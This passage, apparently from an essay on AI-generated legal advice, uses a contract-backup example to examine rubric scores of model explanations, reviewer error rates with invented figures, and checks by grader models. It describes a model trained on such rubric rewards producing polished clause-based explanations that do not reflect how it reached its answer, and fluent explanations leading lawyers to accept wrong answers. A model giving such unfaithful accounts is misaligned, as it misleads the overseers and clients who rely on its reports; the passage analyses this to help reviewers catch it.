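| Total | 30 | 28 (93%) | 9 (30%) |

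Suppose both systems said "no" because most agreements in their training data require recipients to destroy their copies. The short explanation is then the faithful one, but it scores 30%, while the polished one scores 93% even though clause 9 played no part in the answer.

This ranking is right for legal advice. A client needs the argument from clause 9, and a habit found in other contracts is not authority for a legal conclusion. The danger is in using the same scores to train a model. Akyürek and colleagues note that researchers are exploring such criteria as training rewards. A model trained with these weights would earn 19 more points for writing the argument from the clauses, whether or not it had used them to reach its conclusion. Training might also teach it to use the clauses, but the reward doesn't require that.

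Claims about a model's "reasoning process" need the same care. Akyürek and colleagues report that models often reach correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. Their graders read only the responses, so they could tell that the written account left things out, but not how the models reached those conclusions.

The scores could help test faithfulness if lawyers also wrote criteria for a version of the contract edited to allow backups, because a system that always answers "no" would do badly on those criteria.

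### Readers without an answer key

The graders in these studies usually had a reference answer or a list of criteria, and they knew their job was to find faults. A lawyer reviewing advice about the backup instead has the contract, a deadline and a confident explanation. Agreement among the graders is therefore weak evidence of how often that lawyer would notice a wrong answer.

Akyürek and colleagues cite studies from law and several other fields besides grading in which AI assistance made people's decisions more consistent and less tiring. They also cite studies in which it amplified errors when the model's recommendation was wrong or too simple.

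Both effects can occur at once, so an overall improvement in lawyers' work can hide a decline in error detection. Suppose lawyers review 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, either with or without the model's explanations. The figures are invented:

| | Answers only | Answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 80 | 16 | 4 |
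| Total mistakes | 26 | 18 |

With explanations, the lawyers make fewer mistakes overall and probably finish sooner. They reject 12 fewer right answers but accept four more wrong ones, so the firm is worse off only if accepting a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true in legal work, where rejecting a right answer may mean an extra hour of research, while accepting a wrong one may lose the client's case.

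A study that measures only the quality or speed of the finished work can't detect this. An experiment on error detection has to report both kinds of mistake, and it should include wrong answers with persuasive explanations, because busy readers are most likely to accept those.

### What reading does catch

Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile, because readers can spot many faults without knowing anything about the model. A lawyer who reads that the company must destroy the backup under clause 7 can ask whether anyone made a request. Fan and colleagues found flawed legal reasoning and references to incorrect or invented authorities in the LEXam answers. Any criminal lawyer could also have seen the false premise about negligent injury in Jiang and Yang's experiment.

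A reader can also find errors behind a correct conclusion, which a check of the final answer would miss. If the system answers "no" because of clause 7 alone, the company will delete the backup and come to no harm. But the same mistake would matter if the company asked how long it could keep copies under its next agreement. A lawyer who corrects the explanation now can prevent the mistake from causing harm later.

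Reviewers may catch more problems if they assess whether acting on an explanation would work, as the model judge did in Arunkumar's study. In the case of the backup, a lawyer could ask what would follow if the parties extended the project, then check the contract. It also seems sensible for the lawyer to read clauses 7 and 9 and form a view before reading the model's explanation, so that a fluent argument doesn't determine what they look for.

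A second model can do some of this reading cheaply, but the result depends on the model. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave answers higher scores than Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A firm could take the lowest of several models' scores, as they did, and send low-scoring answers to a lawyer. That would produce more false alarms and would not help with errors that all the models share.

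Neither a lawyer nor a model can tell from the explanation alone what is missing. If the other party asked for its information back last week and the system did not have the email, an explanation based on clause 9 will look complete. The reviewer has to check the correspondence to learn that clause 7 now applies too.
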